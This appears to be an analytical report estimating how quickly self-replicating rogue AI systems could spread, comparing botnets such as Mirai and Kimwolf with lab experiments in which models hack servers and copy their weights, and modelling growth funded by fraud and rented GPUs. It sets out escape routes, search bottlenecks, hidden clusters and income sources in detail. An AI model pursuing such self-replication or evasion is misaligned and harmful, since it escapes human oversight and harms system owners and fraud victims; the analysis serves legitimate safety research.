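Mirai spread among cameras, routers and video recorders by logging in with factory-set passwords. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* gives a doubling time of 76 minutes in its first hours. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, found nearly 65,000 infected devices after 20 hours. The two figures are consistent, since growing from one device to 65,000 takes 16 doublings, or about 20 hours at 76 minutes each. The botnet then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices.

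After Mirai's source code became public, competing operators released variants that attacked additional services, and the number of infected devices rose to 600,000 by the end of November 2016. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports that it had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Restarting a device removed Mirai, so the botnet had to keep reinfecting machines to maintain its size.

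Infected devices are hard to count because home connections often change their internet addresses, so one camera can appear under dozens of them. Over seven months, the network that Antonakakis and colleagues monitored received Mirai probes from 55.4 million different addresses, roughly 90 times the botnet's peak size. The researchers therefore counted the hosts actively scanning at the start of each hour.

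Kimwolf grew much more slowly and became much larger. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* dates the botnet's activity from early August 2025. By mid-October it had 800,000 bots, according to Black Lotus Labs researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The researchers also reported a 300% surge in the number of new bots over seven days. By the start of January the botnet had passed 2 million, and Krebs on Security (2026) reports that two-thirds of the infected devices were Android TV boxes with no built-in security.

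No one seems to have published a doubling time for Kimwolf. If it started from one device in early August, it doubled about 20 times in 75 days to reach 800,000 devices, or about once every four days. It took another 80 days to grow to 2 million, a doubling time of about 60 days.

These averages are only descriptive, because Kimwolf was not a true worm. Its operators searched for targets from their own servers, through residential proxy services, which relay customers' traffic through other people's home internet connections. Some of these services let customers reach other devices on the same home network. When the operators do the searching, growth depends on the capacity of their servers and on how many vulnerable devices come within reach, so doubling the number of infected devices does not double the rate at which new ones are found. Mirai was a mixed case, because its infected devices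 searched for targets but a separate server installed the program on them.

Lumen, the telecoms company that runs Black Lotus Labs, began blocking Kimwolf's command servers in October 2025. Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers* reports that the operators initially restored service within hours. Kimwolf lost its main route on 28 December, when the proxy company IPIDEA closed the hole it relied on. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced a takedown. Kimwolf then broke up into more than 20 competing botnets, according to Nokia researchers cited in Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*.

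### When the payload is a model

Slammer, the fastest worm on record, was fast because it was small, so its speed is a poor estimate of the worst case for a rogue AI. Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits per parameter is a 54 GB file, about 144 million times as large as Slammer.

Slammer sent its entire program to every address it tried, and only about one address in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. A worm that did the same with a 54 GB file over a 1 gigabit per second connection would need about 286 days to reach its first victim. A rogue AI would have to search with small messages and transfer the weights only after a successful break-in. The search could then be as fast as an ordinary worm's, but each new copy still couldn't start running until its file had arrived.

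The minimum wait is

transfer time = file size in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second.

| | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, with packet headers | 404 bytes | 3 millionths of a second | 0.2 thousandths of a second |
| Code Red | about 4 KB | 32 millionths of a second | 1.6 thousandths of a second |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 16-bit | 18 GB | 2.4 minutes | 2 hours |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 16-bit | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 6 hours |
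| GLM-5.2, 16-bit | 1,490 GB | 3.3 hours | 7 days |

A speed of 1 Gbit/s is modest for a data-centre server, and 20 Mbit/s is a plausible upload speed for a home connection. If each infected home machine sends the 54 GB file to one new host at a time, the number of infected machines takes at least 6 hours to double. Splitting the file among many senders reduces this minimum only to about 4 hours, because the infected machines must still upload 54 GB between them for each new copy.

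A 4-bit file cuts the wait to a quarter, and downloading from a public repository can cut it further. But somebody could then notice or interrupt the growth at the repository.

Total traffic would also be large. Copying Qwen3.6-27B to 75,000 hosts, the number Slammer infected, would require sending about 4 million GB. At its peak in 2003, Slammer sent about 22 GB per second across the whole internet, enough to knock out parts of it. At that rate, the transfers would take two days. Today's networks carry far more traffic, so the connections of individual machines would probably limit the spread more than total network capacity would.

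On a fast connection, breaking into a machine takes longer than the transfer. Slammer sent the same packet to every machine, but a language model has to read what it finds on a target, write commands, wait for the results and work out what went wrong. Suppose an attempt takes 45,000 tokens and one attempt in three succeeds (both numbers are invented). At 50 tokens per second, the model then spends 15 minutes per attempt and, on average, 45 minutes per machine taken over.

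Next the agent has to install inference software and get the model running. If this requires 150,000 tokens of work, it takes 50 minutes at the same speed.

| Minutes per new copy of Qwen3.6-27B | Data-centre server, 54 GB at 1 Gbit/s | Gaming PC, 13.5 GB at 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about targets | 45 | 45 |
| Transferring the weights | 7 | 90 |
| Installing and starting inference | 50 | 50 |
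| Total | 102 | 185 |

If every copy produces one more per cycle and nobody removes any, the population passes 75,000 after about 16 cycles. That takes a little over a day on the servers and about two days on the gaming PCs, compared with 10 minutes for Slammer. Both estimates for the model are low, since they allow no time for searching and assume that targets never run out. A smaller file would hardly speed up the spread on the servers, where the transfer takes only 7% of the cycle.

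But a powerful server could work on several targets at once. Suppose each copy takes over ten machines per cycle instead of one. Ten transfers of 54 GB over a shared gigabit connection take 72 minutes, so the cycle grows to about 167 minutes, but the population multiplies by 11 each time. The population then doubles about every 48 minutes, which is in the range of Code Red and Mirai but still nearly 500 times slower than Slammer.

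Better hardware and scripts left by earlier copies would reduce the time further. Data-centre connections of 10 Gbit/s are common and would cut the 54 GB transfer to 43 seconds. A worm carrying a model therefore need not take days to double. But to double in seconds, it would have to analyse a target, move tens of gigabytes and start an inference server in that time, and there is no apparent way to do this.

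### What a smaller *N* does

Most infected devices cannot run a capable model, so *N* is much smaller for a rogue AI than for an ordinary worm. This lowers the maximum value of *I*, which cannot exceed *N*. It also makes targets slower to find if the worm searches at random.

The older and still common addressing system of the internet, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses. If an infected host tries *s* random addresses per hour and every vulnerable machine it finds falls to it, then

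β = *s* × *N* / 4.3 billion.

This crude formula comes within about a factor of two of the fitted or measured rates for both worms. For Code Red, with 11 attempts per second and 360,000 vulnerable servers, it gives β = 3.3 per hour, about twice the fitted values. For Slammer, with 4,000 attempts per second and 75,000 servers, it gives 4.2 per minute, compared with a measured 7 per minute.

By the same formula, the average time that one host needs to find a target is inversely proportional to *N*:

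| Usable hosts | Search time at 11 attempts per second | Search time at 4,000 attempts per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 6.5 minutes | 1 second |
| 100,000 | 65 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 10,000 | 11 hours | 1.8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 4.5 days | 18 minutes |

If 10,000 hosts could run a model, it would spend far longer finding each one than installing itself there at Code Red's pace, but at Slammer's pace the search would add little time. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) makes a similar point about ordinary software. A worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines or fewer in under an hour, even though people used to think such populations were too sparse for a scanning worm. However, scanning this fast is very easy to notice.

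Code Red provides a partial test of the formula. The worm became active again on 1 August 2001, after many owners had patched their servers, and Staniford and his co-authors fitted β = 0.7 per hour. They inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of the July figure. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, 77% of their July count. Under the formula, patching alone would then have lowered β only to about 1.4 per hour. The July count was cut short at midnight, which explains some of the difference, and filters that network operators had installed since July may explain more. The worm did spread more slowly among fewer vulnerable servers, but these data are not enough to conclude that β falls exactly in proportion to *N*.

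A rogue AI could work from a list of likely targets instead of searching at random, and it could also search from machines that don't run the model. A million infected cameras and TV boxes, each trying 11 addresses per second, would cover the whole IPv4 range in six and a half minutes. Using such devices, or a good list of targets, would remove most of the extra search time caused by a small *N*, but it would not raise the maximum number of copies.

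Random scanning also misses many machines. The newer addressing system, IPv6, has far too many addresses to try at random, and most home devices sit behind a router that blocks connections from outside. Kimwolf's operators got around the router through the proxy services, which gave them a larger *N* in the equation. Chris Formosa of Black Lotus Labs told CyberScoop that this gave them "an untapped population of bots" that no other botnet had reached.

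A worm directed by a language model might enlarge *N* in the same way. Code Red and Slammer each relied on one flaw, so *N* was the number of machines that still had it, and fell as machines were patched. A model that can try several weaknesses, and perhaps find new ones, could attack machines that a single patch would have protected. Competing human operators took about two months to expand Mirai from 300,000 devices to 600,000 with new methods of attack, and a capable model might need less time. But a new method of attack adds usable hosts only if the machines it reaches have enough memory.

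## What experiments show about AI systems copying themselves onto compromised machines

The estimates above used invented times for reasoning and installation. Since 2025, three research groups have had language models copy themselves onto other machines in the laboratory. They measured how often an attempt succeeds, and their results give some idea of how long one takes. None measured how long a model would need to find a suitable machine on the open internet, which probably affects the growth rate more than anything they did measure.

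### Copying onto a machine the agent may use

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 models an easy version of the task (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). They ran each model in a container (a walled-off part of a computer that behaves like a separate machine), gave it a passkey for requesting a second container, and told it to replicate itself there. The model had to copy its weights and harness across and install any missing software, including some necessary packages that the researchers had deliberately left off the list of requirements. A trial counted as a success if the replica ran separately from the original and answered a greeting.

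Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model and Qwen2.5-32B, each succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a mid-range PC, succeeded three times. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier reported that their own models could complete only a few of the steps of replication. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests underestimated the models, since several models that succeeded at Fudan rank well below OpenAI's on public benchmarks. Any test described here could also be an underestimate, because a better harness might raise the same model's success rate.

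The study gives only an upper limit on the time per copy. The researchers stopped each trial after two hours for models above 30 billion parameters and after 40 minutes for smaller ones, limits chosen mainly to allow for file transfer. If every attempt by Qwen2.5-32B took the full two hours and 70% succeeded, its population would double in about 2.6 hours, though actual attempts were presumably shorter. But both containers were on the same physical server, so the weights never had to cross the internet, and the model received each new machine on request.

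Ten trials per model is also very few. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 40% and 89%.

Newer models needed fewer steps. Llama 3.3 70B needed 18% fewer model calls per successful copy than Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size released less than five months earlier. Progress in AI may shorten the copying cycle as well as raise the success rate. Some models also succeeded when the researchers gave them a target with too little disk space, a restricted network or missing tools.

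Xudong Pan's group has since extended its experiments to include hacking. With a little prompting, models broke into remote computers and copied themselves there to gain resources. Pan says that the chain of abilities needed for uncontrolled spread is becoming technically plausible, but that these results do not prove such spread is about to happen.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published what they believe is the first test in which a model breaks into a machine and copies itself onto it in a single run. The agent received one written instruction and the address of a web application with a single planted flaw. It had to find the flaw, take control of the server and install a model there that answered requests. The researchers ran more than a thousand experiments with 22 versions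 of the instruction.

The commercial models, which cannot read their own weights, installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and the Qwen models copied themselves. These are the results for the first target, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

| Model doing the work | Took control of the server | Left a working copy | Working copies per server controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% | 6% |
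| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 57% |

All three Claude models broke into the server in almost every run. The share of runs that produced a working copy rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6 nine months later, because the models got better at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 got the weights onto the server in 8 of its 36 runs, while Opus 4.6 did so in 35 of 36. Opus 4.5 usually managed the transfer and started an inference server in 26 of its 37 runs, but only six of those servers answered a request. OpenAI's models improved too, from no working copies in 47 runs with GPT-5 to working copies in 33% of runs with GPT-5.4 seven months later.

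Qwen3.6-27B failed to take control in 20 of its 48 runs. In 27 of the other 28, it went on to the copying stage and transferred the weights every time, but in 11 of those 27 it could not start the inference server. A ready-made installation script might prevent many of those 11 failures and raise the success rate from 33% towards 58%. Air and colleagues attribute most failures at the copying stage to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of room for their history, and better engineering could reduce both. So 33% is probably a low estimate of what this model can do against such an easy target, though it would be much too high for a well-defended server.

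These samples are also small, so the true rate could be from about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and from 22% to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B.

Leaving refusals out of the success rate makes sense if no copy would refuse to spread, for example because somebody has trained the refusals out of an open-weight model. It makes less sense for an unmodified model from the public repository. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of its runs against the first target, and counting those runs as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%.

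Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. In the best-known run, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt, and it copied itself to a machine in the United States, from there to Finland, and from Finland to India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, including the transfer of the weights between continents. Nobody intervened, but each machine already held the address of the next target, so the model spent no time searching for one.

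The chain shows that a copy can produce another copy, but a single chain is not enough to estimate a success rate. At 33% per hop, three consecutive hops would succeed about once in 27 attempts. In a larger set of chained tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first hop to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The copies had not become worse at breaking in. Each hop had a different flaw to exploit, and the agents still gained full control in well over 90% of the later runs that they did not refuse. They mostly failed afterwards, when they had to launch the copying process, transfer the weights and get the model running.

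### A worm that chooses its own targets

The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) had to find its own targets. A team based mainly at the University of Toronto built a simulated company network of 33 machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and connected devices. Every machine had at least one known type of weakness, and none ran software to detect or stop an attack. In each of 15 runs, the worm started from one extra machine and operated unattended for seven days.

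| Average per seven-day run | Number | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 | – |
| Machines under full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines running a replica | 20.4 | 62% |

(The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. That figure appears to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses identified.)

The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, which made its logs unreliable, so the team checked the machines directly. About 44% of attempts to gain control succeeded, and the worm launched a replica on 88% of the machines it controlled, so roughly 39% of attempts produced a new replica. Unlike Palisade's agents, the worm had ready-made tools for installing itself, and the model handled installation when those tools failed.

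The worm was far slower than Palisade's chain. It reached an average of about five generations in a week, or at most 33 hours per generation along its longest line of descent. The true figure may be much lower, because the last generation could have started days before the run ended. But even 12 hours would be more than ten times as long as one Palisade hop. A replica in this experiment had to scan the network, choose a machine and find a vulnerability in it, and it often failed and had to try another machine.

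Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed. If every replica had found and infected new machines at the same rate, growth would have been exponential at the start. But this is weak evidence against exponential growth, because the network had only 33 machines. After four doublings the worm would have infected about half of them, and the rest would tend to be harder to infect.

Most of the replicas did not carry a model, because only five of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs. Under the design, replicas on the other machines send their requests to a model running elsewhere. In the 15 main runs, even the GPU machines did not run their own model. The team had 30 physical GPUs for all its parallel experiments, so it put them in a shared pool that answered every replica's requests. Clark's description of a worm that used its victims' GPUs therefore fits the design but not the runs that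 measured its spread. According to the paper, the pool may have made the worm faster than one that starts with a single GPU.

Extrapolating a worm's growth depends on its pool of GPUs. If all its replicas relied on a fixed number of GPUs that were already fully busy, infecting another hundred office PCs would not increase the number of attacks it could work out per hour, and its growth would be linear however many machines it held. To keep growing exponentially, it has to keep capturing GPUs. One GPU can serve dozens of replicas, so the worm doesn't need many, but the number of GPUs must rise along with the number of replicas.

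In a separate test with physical GPUs attached to the targets, the worm set up its own model and launched a working replica in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Multiplying this by the 44% success rate for gaining control gives about 30% per attempt. Palisade measured 33% for Qwen3.6-27B with a different harness and different targets. The two figures agree partly by luck, but a success rate of about a third seems reasonable for a single-GPU model from 2025 or early 2026 attacking poorly protected machines.

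The worm also attacked three machines with flaws made public after its model's training had ended. It could look up public information about the flaws while it ran, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Nobody had to rewrite the worm to exploit these newer flaws, so patching older ones would not necessarily shrink its pool of targets for long.

### From success rates to a doubling time

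Let τ be the time that one attempt takes and *p* the share of attempts that succeed. If each copy makes one attempt after another and nobody removes any copies, the population grows by a factor of 1 + *p* in each period τ, and

doubling time = τ × ln 2 / ln(1 + *p*).

This is the earlier formula for doubling time with *b* = *p* and *d* = 0. For τ, take 45 minutes, the middle of Palisade's range. With the 81% measured for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 45 × 0.693 / 0.593, or about 53 minutes. (The 54 minutes per hop in Palisade's chain are the time in which one copy produced one other copy, and the two figures are close only by coincidence.)

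If the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 every 45 minutes, it grows about 13,000-fold in 12 hours (1.81^16). Palisade built a public simulator that does much the same calculation from the times and success rates it measured. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator produced 13,000 replicas from Opus in 12 hours, assuming an unlimited supply of targets. The website Live in the Future reports that Palisade presents this figure as an upper bound, not a realistic forecast.

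The result depends heavily on both inputs. With 30 minutes per attempt instead of 45, one copy becomes about 1.5 million in 12 hours, and with 60 minutes it becomes about 1,200. The success rate matters just as much:

| Success rate | Measured for | Doubling time at 45 minutes per attempt | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | Opus 4.6, installing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 53 minutes | 13,000 |
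| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B | 1.8 hours | 100 |
| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first hop | 3 hours | 16 |
| 6% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third hop | 8.9 hours | 2 or 3 |

A more basic problem with the figure of 13,000 is that it requires every replica to be as capable as Opus 4.6. Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on the servers it took over, not a copy of itself, and Qwen succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts. If one Opus session kept installing Qwen replicas with 81% success, and each replica then spread with 19% success, there would be about 65 replicas after 12 hours. Making every replica as capable as Opus would require an open-weight model of that quality, stolen weights, or replicas that call Opus over the internet through accounts that Anthropic could close.

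Palisade ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two H100s, so 13,000 copies would also need 26,000 H100s. These would all have to be in machines that the agent could break into and that nobody else was using.

The upper bound still shows how little the copying itself would slow down a capable model. Palisade did not test GLM-5.2, but sending its 372 GB of 4-bit weights over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about 50 minutes. If the rest of an attempt took 45 minutes and GLM-5.2 matched the success rate of Opus 4.6, the number of copies would double in about 1.8 hours. Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, could not complete Anthropic's replication test without help from a larger model, so its *p* is probably close to zero for now, and its small file size makes no difference.

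### Finding a machine that can run the model

Suppose that each copy also has to search for 48 hours before it finds a usable host. This number is an assumption and not a measurement. One attempt then takes 48.75 hours, and at 81% success the doubling time is

48.75 × 0.693 / 0.593 ≈ 57 hours.

The population now takes about a month, rather than 12 hours, to reach 13,000 copies. Faster copying would barely speed this up, since cutting the copying time from 45 minutes to 30 shortens the doubling time by less than 20 minutes.

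The formula for random scanning gives an average search of 48 hours if about 2,300 usable hosts exist on the whole IPv4 internet and each copy tries 11 addresses per second, as Code Red did. Nobody has published a good count of the GPU servers that current models could break into. The search would take about an hour if there were 100,000 of them and more than six weeks if there were 100.

The success rate can also matter less when the search takes up most of the time. With *p* = 0.33 and 48 hours of search before every attempt, the doubling time is nearly five days if a copy abandons a host after one failure. But the Toronto worm returned to difficult machines, and a rogue AI could do the same. If a copy keeps trying the same host until it succeeds, Qwen3.6-27B needs on average a little over two hours after the search and Opus 4.6 just under one, which makes the doubling time about 50 hours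 for Qwen and 49 for Opus. A mediocre model that can retry would spread almost as fast as a very good one, provided that failed attempts don't alert the owner or damage the machine.

Air and colleagues say the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is likely to be finding GPU servers that are "both reachable and exploitable". Their experiments skipped this step by giving the agents the address of a machine that had a suitable GPU, enough disk space for up to 119 GB of weights and a flaw they could exploit. On the internet, an agent would have to find a single machine that meets all these conditions, and only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. An agent cannot always tell from outside which ones do, so it may have to break into many ordinary servers to find one that can run its model. The time it spends reasoning about the unsuitable servers is also part of the search.

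A real target would usually be harder to break into as well. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts found the result less dramatic than it sounds, and notes that the test systems were vulnerable by design. They had no firewall for web traffic, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection. Each application also stored its own server's login details, which real applications rarely do, so a real intruder would normally need further steps to get from the application to the server.

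However, the bottleneck may ease as smaller models become more capable and companies install more GPUs, because both trends add usable hosts and shorten the search for them. Qwen3.6-27B already needs only one data-centre GPU, while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needed two. At 4 bits, Qwen3.6-27B also fits on a good gaming card. Gaming PCs are much more numerous than GPU servers, but most are harder to reach because they sit behind home routers.

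If infected cameras and TV boxes did the scanning and gave the copies a list of hosts, the doubling time could fall back towards 53 minutes. But a list of 2,300 hosts would last only about 11 doublings, or ten hours.

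## How fast a population can grow by earning money and paying for compute

Anyone with a working payment method can rent a machine with a suitable GPU, often within minutes, so a population that rents machines doesn't have to search for vulnerable hosts. Making a copy need not take longer than the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues measured on hacked servers, and most of the time is spent raising the money for the rental.

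### The reinvestment formula

Suppose each copy earns *r* dollars an hour, costs *c* dollars an hour to run, and needs *D* dollars up front to start another copy. A population of *n* copies then has *n*(*r* − *c*) dollars left over every hour. If it spends all of this on new copies, it grows by

d*n*/d*t* = *n*(*r* − *c*)/*D*

copies per hour. This is exponential growth, with (*r* − *c*)/*D* in the place of the worm's contact rate β, so

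doubling time = *D* × ln 2 / (*r* − *c*).

We assume that a copy running on an H100 earns $3 an hour and that renting the card costs $1.50 an hour, which is near the low end of market prices. A copy that buys its card for $30,000 pays no rent, but it still needs electricity, an internet connection and somewhere to put the machine. If these cost $0.30 an hour, the copy has $2.70 an hour left.

| | Up-front cost | Left over per hour | Time for one copy to pay for another | Doubling time |
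|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting, one month prepaid | $1,080 | $1.50 | 30 days | 21 days |
| Renting, one day prepaid | $36 | $1.50 | 24 hours | 17 hours |
| Buying a card | $30,000 | $2.70 | 463 days | 320 days |

The doubling time is shorter than the time one copy needs to pay for another, because new copies also start saving. With a month's prepayment, the first copy saves for 30 days to start the second. Two copies then take 15 days to start the third, and three take 10 days to start the fourth. In a large population, the doubling time settles at 21 days.

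At these rates, one copy becomes 10,000 in nine days if it prepays by the day, in nine months if it prepays by the month, and in almost 12 years if it buys cards. A population that prepays by the day doubles faster than one made up of skilled hacking agents that spend two days searching for each host, which doubles every 57 hours, as calculated above.

The formula slightly overstates the doubling time for renting because it treats the prepayment as a deposit that the provider keeps while also charging rent. The doubling time falls to about 13 days if the prepayment covers the first month of use, and to about 10 hours if it covers the first day.

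When the up-front cost is simply *h* hours of rent, the formula becomes

doubling time = *h* × ln 2 / (*r*/*c* − 1),

so only the ratio of income to rent matters. GLM-5.2 needs eight H100s, or $12 an hour. It would double as fast as in the table if it earned $24 an hour, and at $3 an hour it would soon be evicted. Several agents can share one server, though, which lowers the rent that each has to earn.

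Small changes in price or income have large effects when the margin is thin:

| Income and rent per hour | Doubling time, one month prepaid | Doubling time, one day prepaid |
|---|---|---|
| $10 and $1.50 | 3.7 days | 3 hours |
| $3 and $1.50 | 21 days | 17 hours |
| $3 and $2.35 | 75 days | 2.5 days |
| $1.80 and $1.50 | 104 days | 3.5 days |

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported that the price of renting an H100 GPU on a one-year contract rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026.

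So growth by payment is slow only when margins are thin, when a lot of money is due up front, or when additional copies stop bringing in additional income. The formula ignores this last possibility, because it assumes that the ten-thousandth copy earns as much as the first. If the population's total income cannot exceed *M* dollars an hour, growth stops at

ceiling = *M* / *c*

copies, where the rent uses up everything that comes in.

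### METR's threat model

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) is the best-known attempt to estimate how much money and hardware a rogue population could obtain. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth. Its main example of income is business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a supplier or an executive to trick a company into sending them money. METR estimated that rogue agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

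Judging by FBI figures, this seems to be the right order of magnitude but somewhat high. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $2.77 billion in losses to this fraud in 2024 and about $3 billion in 2025, and five percent of the 2025 figure is $150 million. These totals omit many losses, because many victims never report them and most of the centre's reports come from Americans. In September 2024 the FBI put worldwide exposed losses, which include failed attempts, at $55 billion over about ten years. Five percent of that is roughly $270 million a year.

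Criminals also don't keep everything their victims lose. In 2024 the FBI's recovery team asked banks to stop $848 million in fraudulent transfers, most of them from this type of fraud, and the banks froze about two-thirds of the money. The people who move and launder the rest take a share. A population that caused $150 million in losses might keep half of that money.

| Annual income | H100s it can rent at $1.50 an hour | H100s it can rent at $2.35 an hour |
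|---|---|---|
| $75 million | 5,700 | 3,600 |
| $150 million | 11,400 | 7,300 |
| $270 million | 20,500 | 13,100 |

These ceilings apply to a population whose only income is this one fraud. With an income of $150 million a year and a cost of $3 an hour to run each copy, copies would start to compete for the same victims at about 5,700. The population would then keep growing towards 11,400, but ever more slowly. If copies had to pay for compute a month in advance, the gap between the population and 11,400 would halve every 21 days.

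The 5% share is an assumption. In 2024, it would have meant carrying out about 1,100 of the frauds reported to the FBI, or three a day. A coordinated population of capable agents could plausibly manage that many attempts, but it is harder to say whether they would succeed against companies that use the same kind of AI to check invoices.

Income from this crime would also be irregular. The average reported loss in 2024 was about $129,000, so a copy might earn nothing for months and then receive enough to prepay a month's rent on more than 100 GPUs. A small population would therefore grow in jumps, and how soon it started growing would depend on luck. In a large population, the jumps would average out.

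METR thought the agents could rent compute from smaller providers as well as large cloud companies, and could buy GPUs from retailers or on the second-hand market, so a refusal by the biggest suppliers would not stop them. METR also considered hidden clusters, which are small groups of machines in scattered places that nobody has linked to a rogue AI. It thought authorities would have great difficulty finding and shutting down a population spread across many of these clusters.

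The electricity figures support METR on this point. Ten thousand H100s in one building would draw more than 10 megawatts, which the owner would have to arrange with the power company. The same GPUs split among 1,250 servers at separate sites would draw about 10 kilowatts per site, roughly as much as a home electric car charger.

But hidden clusters are slow to build. Someone has to rent the space, receive the deliveries and connect the machines, so the agents need human helpers, some of whom might reveal the cluster. The population also has to buy the GPUs. At 320 days per doubling, even a population that already owned 300 H100s would need more than four years to reach 10,000.

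Cheaper hardware shortens the doubling time considerably. A PC with a 24 GB gaming card costs perhaps $3,000 and can run Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits. If each PC had $2.70 an hour left over, the population would double in 32 days. A slower machine would probably earn less, and at $0.70 an hour the doubling time would be four months.

METR's authors disagreed about whether a rogue population would reach 10,000 H100-equivalents. Renting that many costs $131 million a year at $1.50 an hour, and buying them costs $300 million. A successful criminal enterprise could afford this. Because 10,000 is well under 1% of the world's data-centre GPUs, rogue agents could get that many even if governments kept them away from nearly all GPUs. It is unclear whether a population could take over a few percent of an established criminal market without provoking a response that reduces its income or leads suppliers to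 close its accounts.

### Can agents obtain hardware?

RepliBench, a set of replication tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. Some involve money and hardware, such as renting a server from a cloud provider or passing an identity check. Black and colleagues tested five leading models on it in early 2025. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That fell to 9 groups when the researchers counted only the hardest version of each task. The models could rent and start cloud servers but had trouble with identity checks.

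Succeeding at least once in ten attempts is an easy standard to meet, since a model with a 7% chance per attempt has about an even chance of doing so. An agent can easily try ten times to install software, but a bank that turns down an applicant with false papers may not accept nine more applications. The scores are therefore better evidence of how models handle the technical tasks than of whether they can pass identity checks.

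Success rates on the Institute's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The Institute also said that a replication attempt was unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. Most of the tests cover one part of the process in a simulated environment, so a score of 60% does not mean that a model would complete the whole process 60% of the time.

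None of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face tried to pay for hardware. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that they earned nothing and held no money, and that somebody else was paying for every machine they accessed. *On the Loose* adds that obtaining replacement compute would have been rational if they had wanted to survive a shutdown. The fact that they didn't try to buy any is weak evidence about their abilities, since their task gave them little reason to. But it means the best-documented rogue incident so far provides no figure for *r*, *c* or *D*.

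### Can they earn more than they cost?

A copy that rents an H100 at $1.50 an hour has to earn $1,080 a month to cover the rent. Many freelancers earn more than that, but it was a difficult target for the AI agents of 2025.

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business settings, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. In about a month its net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800, partly because it sold goods below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. A second phase with newer models and better tools was mostly profitable by the end of the year.

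Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending-machine business for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Its profit was about 86 cents per simulated hour, less than the cost of renting an H100 for an hour. But a simulated year takes far less than a year of computing, so an agent could run several such businesses on one GPU if it could find customers and somebody to fill the machines.

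Tests of AI agents on paid remote work give very different results depending on the type of work. *SWE-Lancer* (2025), by OpenAI, used 1,488 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed jobs worth about $400,000. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, used 240 projects from a wider range of fields, including architecture, video and game design. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them and would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $144,000. Claude Opus 4.5 later raised the record to 3.75%.

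In both tests, the researchers gave the agents their jobs. A rogue agent would have to find clients, build a reputation and handle complaints, as any freelancer does, without revealing what it is. The income figures are therefore too high in this respect. They are also out of date, since GLM-5.2 is probably a better worker than any model tested. But each copy needs $8,640 a month to rent eight H100s, unless it shares them with other copies.

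Stealing money through flawed software requires neither clients nor a reputation. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically, so a mistake in one can let an outsider empty it. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published a test in which AI agents looked for such mistakes on simulated copies of blockchains. The agents wrote working attacks worth a total of $4.6 million against contracts that thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended.

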